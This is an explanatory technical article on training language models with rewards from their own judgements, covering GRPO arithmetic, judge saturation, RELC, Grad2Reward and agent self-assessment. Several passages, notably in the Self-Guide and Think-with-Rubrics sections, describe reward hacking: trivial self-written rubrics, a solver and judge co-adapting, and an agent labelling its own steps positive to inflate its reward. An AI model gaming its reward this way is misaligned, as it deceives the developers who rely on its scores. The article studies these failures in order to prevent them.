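# Self-critique rewards: reinforcement learning in which a language model grades its own outputs

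## What a self-critique reward is and how it is computed

A self-critique reward is a training signal that a language model produces by judging its own answers. The model writes an answer to a prompt. The training program then prompts the same model to judge how good the answer is and converts its reply into a number. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from examples to copy.

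Most rewards for language models come from outside the model being trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. The reward model then grades the language model's output. In mathematics and programming, the reward can often be based on whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a stronger training signal.

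Human comparisons take time and money, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) add in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the comparisons may limit a model to the level of the people who made them. Many tasks, such as medical consultation and creative writing, have no automatic check (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Grad2Reward*). A developer could use a stronger language model as the grader, but that also costs money, and the model being trained then learns partly from the stronger one's knowledge. A model that judges its own outputs needs no separate grader, but the judging still takes computing time. In each round of training, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had a model write 7 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judge every answer 11 times, for a total of roughly 385,000 judgements.

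### The basic terms

The policy is the system that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model, and each action is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one. The program repeats this step for each token in the answer, so the same policy can answer the same prompt in different ways.

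The reward is a number meant to measure how good an answer is. The model usually receives it once, at the end of the text. Wang and colleagues distinguish this outcome reward from a process reward, which is based on the steps leading to the answer.

The judge is the model that evaluates the answer. If the judge is the policy, or an earlier copy of it, the result is a self-critique reward. A reward from a human, a separate reward model, a classifier or a test is an outside reward. Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a general formula for the reward of an answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

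$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $c_k$ is one criterion, $s$ is the judge's score for the answer on that criterion, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight.

Whether a reward of 4 out of 5 is good depends on what the policy usually gets, so training uses the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than the policy's usual answer to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues describe most training methods in a common form. For each token, the program works out how to change the model's weights to make the token more probable, then multiplies that change by a coefficient. When a model learns by copying good examples, the coefficient is 1 for every token. In the reinforcement learning methods below, it is essentially the advantage, so a positive value makes the token more probable, a negative value makes it less probable, and zero leaves its probability unchanged.

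### What PPO, GRPO and DPO do with a score

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network, the value model, to predict the reward the policy will usually get. The advantage is the difference between the actual result and that prediction. PPO also limits the size of each update, and RLHF normally adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: policy, reference, reward and value. Textbooks often call the value model "the critic", which can be confusing here because it predicts rewards and doesn't write critiques.

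Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. The policy answers the same prompt several times (64 times in that paper's own training), and the average of the group stands in for the usual reward. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. In the basic version every token of the answer gets the same advantage. A good paragraph and a blunder in the same answer therefore rise or fall together.

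Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only two answers and a label for the better one. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a reference model as the baseline. The self-scores are used to choose the pair, but standard DPO ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. Yuan and colleagues had their model score four answers to each prompt, took the highest and the lowest, and discarded the pair if the scores were equal.

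### Which copy of the model judges

Before training starts, a developer has to decide which copy of the model judges the outputs, whether to use an outside reward as well, and what form the judgement takes. Two methods described as self-rewarding can differ on all three.

A frozen judge is a copy of the policy whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. Zhang and colleagues use a copy of the initial policy, reasoning that a fixed judge gives a stable signal. To test whether a larger judge would do better, they replaced the self-judge of their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with models of 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters in turn. On four sets of medical and scientific questions, the best of the larger judges produced a policy that scored between 0.3 and 1.8 points higher than the self-judged one. Training with the self-judge had raised the score on HealthBench, one of the medical sets,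 from 32.2 to 44.5, so the larger judges added little by comparison.

The comparison makes self-judgement look somewhat better than it is, because the rubrics came with the datasets. The small model only had to decide whether an answer met a given criterion, which is presumably easier than working out what a good answer to a medical question should contain.

A live judge shares the policy's current weights or changes along with them. In Yuan and colleagues' scheme, the model from each round writes and judges the training data for the next, in the hope that its judgement improves along with its writing. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains a single set of weights in two roles, a solver that writes research reports and an evaluator that picks the rubrics for grading them. The evaluator earns a reward when its rubrics lead to reports whose conclusions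 agree. Nobody has to know the right conclusion to compute this reward, but agreement is only weak evidence that the conclusions are correct, since several reports can reach the same false conclusion.

Shared weights carry a further risk, which *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes for agents that split a task into subtasks and write a rubric for each. If the final task reward trains both the rubric writer and the solver, they can adapt to each other, and rubric scores then rise without any improvement in quality. The paper instead trains the rubric writer on verified results. When the agent hands over a subtask, the program copies the state of the environment and runs the subtask several times from there. A rubric gets a high reward if it ranks the runs that succeeded above the runs that failed. A frozen judge cannot adapt to the policy, though the policy can still learn what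 the judge overrates.

### Whether an outside reward counts as well

Self-judgement can be the whole reward or part of it. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes a rubric and then its answer. One reward measures how well the answer meets the model's own rubric, another measures how well it meets an outside rubric, and a weight α sets the mixture. At α = 0 the reward is entirely self-generated. The model could cheat by writing a rubric that almost any answer would satisfy, so the paper adds a term that discourages short lists of trivial criteria. A run using only the self-generated reward and a run using only outside rubrics scored within three points of each other on each of the six reported measures, and neither was ahead on all six.

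*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses self-judgement to supplement tests when training software agents. Tests first check whether each attempt at a programming task worked. The language model then compares pairs of attempts that had the same outcome, and a statistical model similar to those used for chess ratings turns the comparisons into a score for each attempt. The training program ignores scores close to the middle, centres the rest on zero and scales them to between −1 and 1. These scores matter most when every attempt fails, because the tests then give all attempts the same reward and only the self-judgements provide the differences GRPO needs.

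### The forms a judgement can take

The simplest self-critique reward is a score. Under the prompt that Yuan and colleagues use, the judge awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage of a substantial part of the question, a useful answer to its basic elements, a clear and well-organised reply in the manner of an assistant, and an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The judge justifies the total in up to 100 words, then gives the number in a fixed format. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a simpler baseline, in which the judge rates the whole answer from 1 to 10 and the program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

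A judge can also answer yes or no. *RLSR* (2025) has a model mark its own solutions to integrals as right or wrong. For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues ask for one true-or-false verdict per criterion. The program adds the weights of the criteria the judge marks true and divides by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely diagnosis, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and −4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that does only the first two earns (5 + 3)/8 = 1. An answer that names the diagnosis but recommends an unsafe dose earns (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

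The negative weight in that example matters. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions, compared yes-or-no scoring with a three-way scheme that takes credit away for incorrect content. The yes-or-no runs reached higher rewards in training (0.780 to 0.802, against 0.751 to 0.753) but averaged lower on the medical tests (49.26 against 51.51). According to the paper, this is because a longer answer touches on more criteria and earns credit for them, even if some of what it adds is unsupported.

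In pairwise ranking, the judge picks the better of two answers. This avoids the problem of many answers bunching at the top of a scoring scale, but the number of comparisons grows quickly (four answers make 6 pairs, seven make 21), and an answer's result depends on which answers it was compared with.

Finally, a judgement can apply to parts of the text. Some methods ask the judge to name the good or bad phrases. Zhang and colleagues instead have the judge give a single verdict per criterion, then calculate how much each token of the answer contributed to that verdict. They take the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model, and multiply the gradient by the embedding. They then convert these values into shares that add up to one and divide the answer's reward among the tokens according to those shares.

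### One training step

With a numerical score and GRPO, a single step runs as follows.

1. The program picks a prompt, and the policy writes several answers to it.
2. The program inserts each answer into a judging prompt, together with the question and the rubric, and sends it to the judge. The judge writes a short justification and a verdict.
3. The program extracts the number from the judge's text. *Meta-Rewarding* does this by matching text patterns, throws out any judgement without a valid score on the five-point scale, and averages the others. The averaging matters because a judge that samples its words at random can give the same answer a 4 on one reading and a 5 on the next. Yuan and colleagues average three judgements per answer.
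4. The program compares the scores within the group and computes an advantage for each answer.
5. The program updates the policy's weights, so that tokens from answers with positive advantages become more probable and tokens from answers with negative advantages less so.

If the judge is live, step 5 also changes the judge, even if nobody intended to train it. With DPO, the program collects pairs over many prompts before it updates the model. Yuan and colleagues gathered 3,964 pairs to train the second model in their series and 6,942 to train the third.

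### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and gives them the scores 4, 4, 5 and 3. The mean is 4, so the answers differ from it by 0, 0, +1 and −1. The standard deviation is about 0.71, and dividing by it gives advantages of 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41. The update makes the third answer more likely and the fourth less likely, and it does nothing with the first two. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends partly on the convention for the standard deviation. The version that divides by one less than the number of answers gives ±1.22, and the pattern is the same.)

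The table shows what happens to these advantages if the judge becomes more generous.

| Change in the judge | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 0, 0, +1.41, −1.41 |
| One extra point for every answer, no upper limit | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 0, 0, +1.41, −1.41 |
| One extra point for every answer, upper limit of 5 | 5, 5, 5, 4 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Full marks for every answer | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
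| One extra point for the first answer only | 5, 4, 5, 3 | +0.90, −0.30, +0.90, −1.51 |

If the judge adds one point to every answer's score, the mean also rises by one point, so the extra point cancels when the mean is subtracted. A lenient judge therefore trains the policy exactly as a strict one would, provided it raises all scores equally and the top of the scale caps none of them. PPO reaches the same result more slowly, because its value model has to learn to predict the higher scores. DPO is unaffected because it uses only the order of the answers, which stays the same.

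With an upper limit of 5, the best answer gets the same score as two mediocre ones, and therefore the same advantage, so the policy can only learn from the group to avoid the worst answer. If every answer scores 5, the standard deviation is zero. A small constant in the formula prevents a division by zero, but all the advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from the four answers and at least four judgements.

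GRPO has a different problem when the scores are nearly identical. Suppose repeated judgements average 4.9, 4.9, 5.0 and 4.8. The advantages are again 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a gap of a tenth of a point count as much as the full-point gap did earlier. If the small gap is only noise in the judge's scores, the policy learns from it as strongly as from a real difference of a full point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a proposal to drop the division. This would weaken the signal from hard questions that the policy almost always gets wrong and occasionally gets right, which may be the questions it could learn the most from.

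### When scores reach the ceiling

Researchers call this crowding at the top of the scale saturation. It can happen because the answers have improved beyond what the rubric can distinguish, or because the judge has started to give higher scores for the same quality. *Meta-Rewarding*, which trains a model to judge as well as to write, tested for the second cause by having successive versions of the judge score answers from the same original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over two rounds of training, the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Better writing cannot explain the rise, because the model that wrote the answers had not changed. However, the judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, despite instructions to use whole numbers, and this made high-scoring answers a little easier to distinguish.

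GRPO's arithmetic is the same whoever does the judging, so other training with rubrics is informative too. *EvoRS* (2026) compared a model's answers before training with its answers after 120 steps. Under a checklist, the average score rose from 0.878 to 0.945, and the share of groups in which every answer received the same score rose from 18.8% to 53.1%. More than half of the groups would then have provided no learning signal under GRPO. Under a rubric with continuous scores, the average rose from 0.645 to 0.785. *ConRub-Med* found a smaller increase in exact ties, from 2.80% of groups in the first pass over the data to 7.73% in the third. Perfect scores accounted for 64.6% of the ties at first and 85.2% later. How fast a reward saturates appears to depend heavily on the scoring scheme.

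An accurate judge can saturate as well. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined groups of four answers late in training. An 8-billion-parameter judge that had done well on a fixed set of test answers gave nearly constant scores within every group. A similar judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores, and an external model rated the policy trained with it highest. The comparison covered only eight groups per judge, so the evidence is tentative. A plausible explanation is that a test set contains both good and bad answers, whereas late in training the judge has to distinguish between answers of similar quality.

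Rewriting the judging prompt can make a judge less lenient. *CogEvol* (2026) used a vision-language model to grade educational web pages. With the original prompts, the model gave full marks for scientific correctness to 91% of pages from an untrained baseline. The revised prompts described an ordinary page and a good page, which gave the judge a standard for the middle of the scale. With these prompts, 3% of the same baseline's pages received full marks, and the average score fell from 4.88 to 3.54.

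Pairwise comparison is the other common remedy, but it can also fail. *QUEST* (2026), a system for research tasks, found that rubric scores were about 1 in roughly half of cases. It switched to comparing each report with one from a stronger teacher model, but the policy lost nearly every comparison, so the scores clustered at zero and were just as useless. *QUEST* then replaced both methods with a third design, also pairwise. *ConRub-Med* kept its scores and used comparisons only to break ties. Of 847 tied groups, 90 ended up with a usable signal. In most of the others, the judge showed no consistent preference when the order of the two answers was swapped.

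### Bias that differs between answers

Saturation wastes effort, but a judge that unfairly favours some answers does more harm because it pushes the policy in the wrong direction. In the last row of the table, the judge gives an extra point to only the first answer, perhaps because it is longer or sounds confident. That answer's advantage rises from 0 to +0.90, equal to that of the best answer in the group. The second answer's advantage falls from 0 to −0.30, although its score is unchanged. Subtracting the mean would cancel the bias only if it raised every score equally.

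Judges can be wrong quite often without doing this kind of damage. In *RLSR*, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged its own solutions to simple integrals, and the researchers checked its verdicts against known solutions. It passed about 10% of the wrong solutions and failed about 10% of the right ones, at fairly constant rates, and the model still improved on both training and test problems. Part of the measured gain came from tidier formatting, since the formal checker had at first rejected correct solutions for how they were written. With 10% error rates, a right solution earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap is 0.8, compared with 1 under a perfect judge, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction.

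That calculation assumes the errors are random. If the 10% of wrong solutions that pass have something in common, such as a confident tone or a particular layout, each update makes that feature slightly more common, and the error rate does not stay at 10%.

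## Critiques of parts of an answer and the speed of learning

Suppose a policy writes an answer of twenty sentences, one of which is false, and the judge gives the answer a low score. The score does not identify the false sentence, so basic GRPO makes all twenty sentences less likely. The policy can still learn from such scores, because over many answers the sound sentences appear in both high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Their increases and decreases in probability roughly cancel, while the false sentence mostly becomes less likely. This averaging takes many samples, and more as answers get longer.

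Credit assignment is the task of working out which choices led to a reward. PPO's value model does some of it, because it predicts the final reward from each partial text, and a sentence that lowers the prediction gets a lower advantage. But the value model must learn those predictions from the same end-of-text scores.

A judge can read the answer and mark a false sentence. Rewards that arrive throughout the text are called dense, and a single reward at the end is called sparse. Earlier projects paid people to mark each part of an answer, which is expensive and tends to produce a reward model that works for only one task.

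### RELC's reward

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, gave the marking to a language model. Their method, RELC (Rewards from Language model Critique), adds two rewards together at each token:

$$r_t = \alpha_1\, r_t^{\text{outside}} + \alpha_2\, r_t^{\text{judge}}$$

The outside reward is zero except at the last token, which receives the score for the whole text. The judge's reward applies only to the tokens that the judge marked. The judge is frozen, and its prompt contains a description of the task, three worked examples and the policy's text. In some tasks the prompt also includes the outside score, to keep the marks consistent with it. PPO trains the policy on the combined reward.

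In the sentiment task, the policy is given the opening words of a film review and should continue them into positive text. The outside reward is a classifier's raw score, which is higher for more positive text and can fall below zero. The judge lists the positive and negative phrases. Each token gets +1 if it is in a positive phrase and −1 if it is in a negative one. The weights are α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.2.

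A classifier might give the sentence "The acting was superb but the plot was dull" a score of −2. If each word is one token, PPO credits each word with the sum of the rewards from that word onward. With the classifier's score alone, this sum is −2 for all nine words. If the judge also marks "superb" as positive and "dull" as negative, the sum is −2.0 for the first four words and −2.2 for the last five. The words "but the plot was" share the penalty for "dull" because they precede it. The gap is small, but it separates the two halves of the sentence after a single sample, which the classifier's score alone cannot do.

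The marks also change the total, and the formula does not prevent them from canceling the classifier's score. Ten extra tokens that the judge marks as positive would add 10 × 0.2 = 2, which offsets the classifier's −2. The continuations in this experiment had 15 to 20 tokens, so the policy would have to fill at least half the text with praise, and the classifier would normally give such a text a higher score. The cancellation therefore requires the judge and the classifier to disagree, as they might over a review that praises the costumes and the music at length before calling the film unwatchable.

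### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that estimates how promising each state is. For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The added reward for moving from state *s* to the next state *s′* is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

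where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, the guarantee holds however wrong the potential is. For tasks that end, the one condition is that every final state has a potential of zero.

The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1, the value in RELC's experiments. In the sum of the rewards over a whole text, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The last is zero, so the sum is −Φ(prompt). This shifts the total for every answer to the same prompt by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

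In the example of the ten extra positive tokens, let the potential be 0.2 times the number of positive tokens so far minus the number of negative ones. Each positive token then adds 0.2 to the reward when the policy writes it, as in RELC. The potential returns to zero at the end of the text, so the final step subtracts everything the marks had added, including the 2 from the ten tokens, and the total stays at −2. RELC adds the 2 without subtracting it later, so it lacks the guarantee.

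Shaping can speed up learning even though it adds the same total reward to every answer. Under PPO, the sum of rewards from a given token onward becomes the final score minus the potential of the text before that token. A good potential leaves the value model less to predict, while a poor one adds noise that the value model has to learn to remove. Shaping has no effect in basic GRPO, which uses one total reward per answer, because subtracting the group's mean removes any amount added equally to every total.

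The guarantee is less clear if the judge keeps learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time. *Length Value Model* (2026), which applies shaping to token-by-token generation, recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee does not directly cover one that changes with the policy. RELC's judge is fixed, but the guarantee does not apply to its marks because they are not differences in a potential.

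Whether the judge rewards good steps or marks faults affects what the policy may learn instead of the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer attempts. In RELC's other two tasks, the judge marks only faults, which presumably favours short or bland text with little to mark instead.

Dividing the outside score among the tokens, instead of adding to it, also keeps the total unchanged. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) divides the score using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among contributors. The token rewards add up to the score for the whole text, and the work includes a theorem that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

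### RELC's experiments

Most of the main results from Cao and colleagues come from runs in which GPT-3.5 judged the much smaller GPT-2 Large, which is not self-critique. In a separate set of runs, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters judged its own text. Developers have since built much more capable models than any of these.

| Task | Policy and judge | Measure | PPO | RELC | Measured with the training reward? |
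|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2, judged by GPT-3.5 | Positive continuations of negative prompts | 43.13% | 59.06% | No |
| Detoxification | GPT-2, judged by GPT-3.5 | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 tries | 4.4% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Detoxification | Llama 2, judged by itself | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 tries | 12.53% | 3.68% | Yes |
| Summarisation | GPT-2, judged by GPT-3.5 | Score from a preference model | 3.25 | 3.88 | Yes |

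The self-critique row, which uses Llama 2, is in one respect the most reliable comparison in the table because it doesn't depend on results from earlier papers. For GPT-2 on sentiment and detoxification, Cao and colleagues took the PPO figures from earlier papers, whose training set-ups may have differed from theirs. Prompting Llama 2 to avoid toxic language, with one or three examples, left the chance of a toxic continuation at 30.9% or 32.5%. Yet the same model could recognise toxic phrases well enough that training with its own critiques removed most of them. This is an instance of the generation-verification gap, which the next section covers.

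Llama 2 also graded its own outputs on sentiment and summarisation tasks, and it learned faster on both than with PPO alone. For sentiment, the evidence is a training curve of the classifier's score, which was part of the reward.

Detoxification has the same problem. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, supplied both the training reward (one minus its toxicity score) and the test measure. PPO trained on the same score, so the comparison is a fair test of which method lowers that score more, but it doesn't establish that people would find the text less offensive. For sentiment, the GPT-2 test used a different classifier from the one in training, so the gain from 43.13% to 59.06% is more convincing evidence that the text became more positive.

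The summarisation experiments used the same preference model, trained on 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, for both the reward and the test score. It matched human choices on about 76% of held-out comparisons. As the preference score rose, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries, fell from 34.78 before reinforcement learning to 30.81 with PPO and 29.32 with RELC. Overlap is a poor measure of a summary's quality, but the opposite trends leave some doubt about what improved.

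Five human raters scored summaries of 200 posts and rated RELC above both PPO and the original model on coverage, coherence and factuality, with the clearest lead on factuality. The raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.65 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, GPT-3.5 was the judge in the runs behind the main summarisation results, and Cao and colleagues give no separate human ratings for the self-critique run.

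They also trained a summariser with ROUGE-1 as the outside reward. The judge's marks did not clearly make the ROUGE score rise faster, although the preference score did. Marks on irrelevant or false phrases indicate little about which words a particular person used in a reference summary. Marks appear to speed up learning only if they concern the same qualities as the outside score.

Cao and colleagues repeated the detoxification run with random marks to test whether the placement of the marks mattered. They rewarded randomly chosen tokens, keeping the share the same as the real judge marked. The random marks did not help, which rules out the idea that any extra reward along the way speeds up learning.

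They concluded that the judge's accurate credit assignment explains the gain. The experiment doesn't quite establish that. The real marks show where the toxic words are, and their number shows how toxic the text is overall, but random marks lose both. The information about overall toxicity could help by itself, as another rating of the whole text. In fact, a detoxification run that used only the judge's marks as the reward, without the Perspective score, also beat PPO. A run that added up the judge's marks and gave the total as the reward at the last token would have separated the two explanations.

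### Reading credit from the judge's gradients

RELC's judge has to copy out the phrases it wants to mark. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in Grad2Reward, the method with the frozen self-judge from the previous section. If the judge decides that an answer meets a criterion, one backward pass through the judge gives each token's attribution score, which is the product of the gradient $g_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ described there:

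$$b_t = g_t^{\top} e_t$$

The product estimates how much the log-probability of the verdict would fall if the program replaced the token's embedding with zeros. This first-order estimate assumes that the slope at the actual embedding stays constant all the way to zero. A language model's output rarely changes linearly over that distance, so the scores are rough.

A softmax function turns the scores into shares, and each token receives its share of the reward. A token's return is its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens in the answer. The program then computes advantages as in basic GRPO, except that the mean and standard deviation cover the returns of every token in the group.

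Suppose one answer has four tokens and meets its only criterion, earning a reward of 1 that is split among the tokens in shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The returns are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. A second four-token answer fails the criterion, so its returns are all 0. The mean of the eight returns is about 0.34 and the standard deviation about 0.42. The first answer's advantages are +1.58, +1.35, +0.87 and −0.57, and the second answer's are all −0.81.

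The last token of the good answer gets a negative advantage although nothing is wrong with it, because most of the credit went to earlier tokens and little remained. This adds noise, but the effect largely averages out over many samples, since any other token in that position would have had the same disadvantage.

The example also shows two limits of the method. A softmax never produces a negative share, so even a token that counted against a true verdict gets a little credit for it. And when an answer fails a criterion, every token gets zero reward for that criterion, so Grad2Reward cannot identify which part of the answer went wrong. It gives detailed feedback only on content the judge found in the answer, whether good content under positive criteria or bad content under criteria with negative weights.

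Grad2Reward learned faster than GRPO with one score per answer. On two sets of medical questions, GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many training steps to reach the same level. The Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters reached a final score of 44.5 on HealthBench with Grad2Reward and 39.5 with GRPO, and Grad2Reward led by 1.9 to 2.8 points on the other three sets of questions. Two larger models that were not used in training graded the answers, and both scored Grad2Reward above GRPO in every comparison.

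The results depend heavily on how the program divides the credit, and a poor division can be worse than none. Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler rules that use the size of each gradient but ignore its direction. They report that both rules beat GRPO on all four sets, but the row labelled GRPO in that comparison repeats the scores of the untrained model. Compared with the GRPO scores in their main results, the simpler rules score higher on RaR-Medicine and ResearchQA and lower on HealthBench and RaR-Science. One rule scored 38.0 on HealthBench, compared with 39.5 for GRPO, which does not divide the credit.

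In the previous section's comparison, larger judges did not always produce better policies. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters produced the best policy on ResearchQA (56.8, against 55.0 for the self-judge) but worse policies than the self-judge on both medical sets. A judge with 30 billion parameters produced the best policy on HealthBench (45.9).

All these results depend on the rubrics that came with the datasets. The questions and criteria in ResearchQA, for example, come from published survey articles. If a model wrote its own rubric and left out a point it didn't know, the point would still be missing however the credit was divided.

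### Agents that grade their own steps

Credit assignment is harder still for agents, because a task can take dozens of actions and the environment often reports only success or failure at the end. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, have the agent assess itself along the way. Under their method, Self-Guide, the model reads the history of the attempt before each action, writes a brief reason and labels the latest step positive, neutral or negative. The model then sees its own assessment when it chooses the next action. During training, the program also converts the labels to +0.1, 0 and −0.1 and adds them to the environment's reward:

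$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

The judge here is live, and GRPO trains the labelling and the acting together.

Each label applies to a single step, but the program adds the labels up before GRPO compares the attempts, so all the tokens in an attempt still share one advantage. The labels help by ranking attempts that would otherwise tie, such as two failures where one got much closer to the goal. A potential-based reward would have no effect here, since it would add the same amount to every attempt from the same starting point. Self-Guide's reward can only work by changing the ranking, and the new ranking can be wrong.

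Rewarding these labels can make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an attempt can last 50 steps. If success earns 1 and each positive label earns 0.1, an agent that succeeds in ten steps and labels them all positive gets 2, while one that fails after 50 steps and labels them all positive gets 5. The model could raise its reward just by labeling more steps positive, a form of reward hacking that a later section examines.

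In the Self-Guide paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is not potential-based, and they use a schedule for λ to limit the harm this can cause. For the first 40 of 100 training steps, λ is zero, so the labels guide the agent's actions but add nothing to its reward. λ then rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns to zero by step 80. For the last 20 steps, the agent trains on the environment's reward alone.

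The schedule made a large difference for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without self-assessment | 32.0% |
| Labels as guidance and as full reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Labels as guidance only | 49.2% |
| Labels as reward from step 40, never withdrawn | 53.2% |
| Full schedule | 56.3% |

Rewarding the labels from the start lowered performance by almost ten points compared with never rewarding them. The policy was learning to satisfy a judge that was not yet good at assessing the task. The judge improved with training. When the researchers kept the policy fixed and gave it guidance from the model at training steps 10, 40 and 80, the success rates were 18%, 25% and 27%, respectively.

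The table also shows that guidance accounted for 17.2 points of the improvement and the reward for 7.1. Guidance contributed more than the reward in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment that the researchers tested. Adding the reward to the guidance raised scores by between 0.8 and 8.5 points. All scores came from the environment's own test of success, so generous labels could not inflate them.

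### A critique as context instead of a score

The benefit of guidance suggests that a critique can be more useful as text than as a number. Self-distillation applies this idea to training. The model first answers a question without help, as the student. The same model then processes that answer as the teacher, with extra information in its prompt, and assigns probabilities to the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives each position its own target, and nobody has to convert a criticism into a score.

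The extra information can take several forms. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses feedback from the environment, such as the results of a programming attempt. In one experiment in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), the model critiques its own failed answer to a multiple-choice question. It knows only the letter of the correct option, so it has to work out where its reasoning failed.

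Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether such a teacher reacts where the student goes wrong. They collected incorrect answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems and had strong models identify the erroneous sentences. Adding the correct solution to the teacher's prompt shifted its probabilities hardly more at the errors than elsewhere. Averaged over a whole answer, the shifts did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The teacher had the information it needed, but predicting the next token did not require it to compare the answer with the solution and look for mistakes.

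When the prompt instead contained a critique that quoted the faulty sentence and explained the error, the teacher became more likely at that sentence to continue with words such as "Wait" and "But", which often begin a correction.

The quality of the critique is then the bottleneck. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, critiquing its own answers given the correct solution, quoted something within five sentences of a real error in only 18% to 21% of wrong answers. GPT-5.2 did so in 57% to 67% of the same answers, though its score may be inflated because it had also helped to vet the list of errors. Part of the small model's trouble was inaccurate copying, as 23% to 36% of its quotations did not match the text. Larger models did better at this kind of self-critique. With its own critiques in the prompt, a model with 32 billion parameters reacted more strongly at its errors than a 7-billion-parameter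 model from the same family.

These figures suggest that RELC's success may not extend to mathematics. A toxic word is toxic wherever it appears, so a modest judge can find it by reading, but finding the wrong step in a proof takes much the same kind of reasoning as writing the proof. If a small model used RELC's method on its own mathematics, it would penalize the wrong sentences, or none, in about four out of five wrong answers.

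One remedy is to test the judge's choice before assigning credit. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge picks the part of an agent's attempt that seems decisive, and the program reruns the task from that point. The outcomes of the new runs determine how much credit that part gets, so a poor choice by the judge wastes some computing time but doesn't directly create a false reward.

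Feedback in the prompt does not always help either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors. Self-distillation scored 26.3% with detailed feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it. Results varied by more than eight points between runs, so it is uncertain whether the feedback did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. The environment already gave a graded score for speed, which may have left little for the feedback to add.

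### What the judging costs

If dense rewards divide the number of training steps by *k*, and judging raises the compute per step by a fraction *c*, training takes less compute overall when 1 + *c* is less than *k*. For Grad2Reward, *k* is at least 1.7, so it saves compute if its extra work adds less than 70% to the compute of a GRPO step.

GRPO with a self-judge already generates the verdicts, so the extra work is mainly the backward passes. Zhang and colleagues use 32 prompts per step and 8 answers to each prompt. With ten criteria per question, that would be 2,560 verdicts and up to as many backward passes. A backward pass that stops at the embeddings takes roughly as much compute as reading the text once, so the compute used for judging would at most about double. Writing the answers and updating the policy also take up a good part of each step, so a net saving in compute is plausible.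 But this is only an estimate, because Zhang and colleagues count training steps, not computing time.

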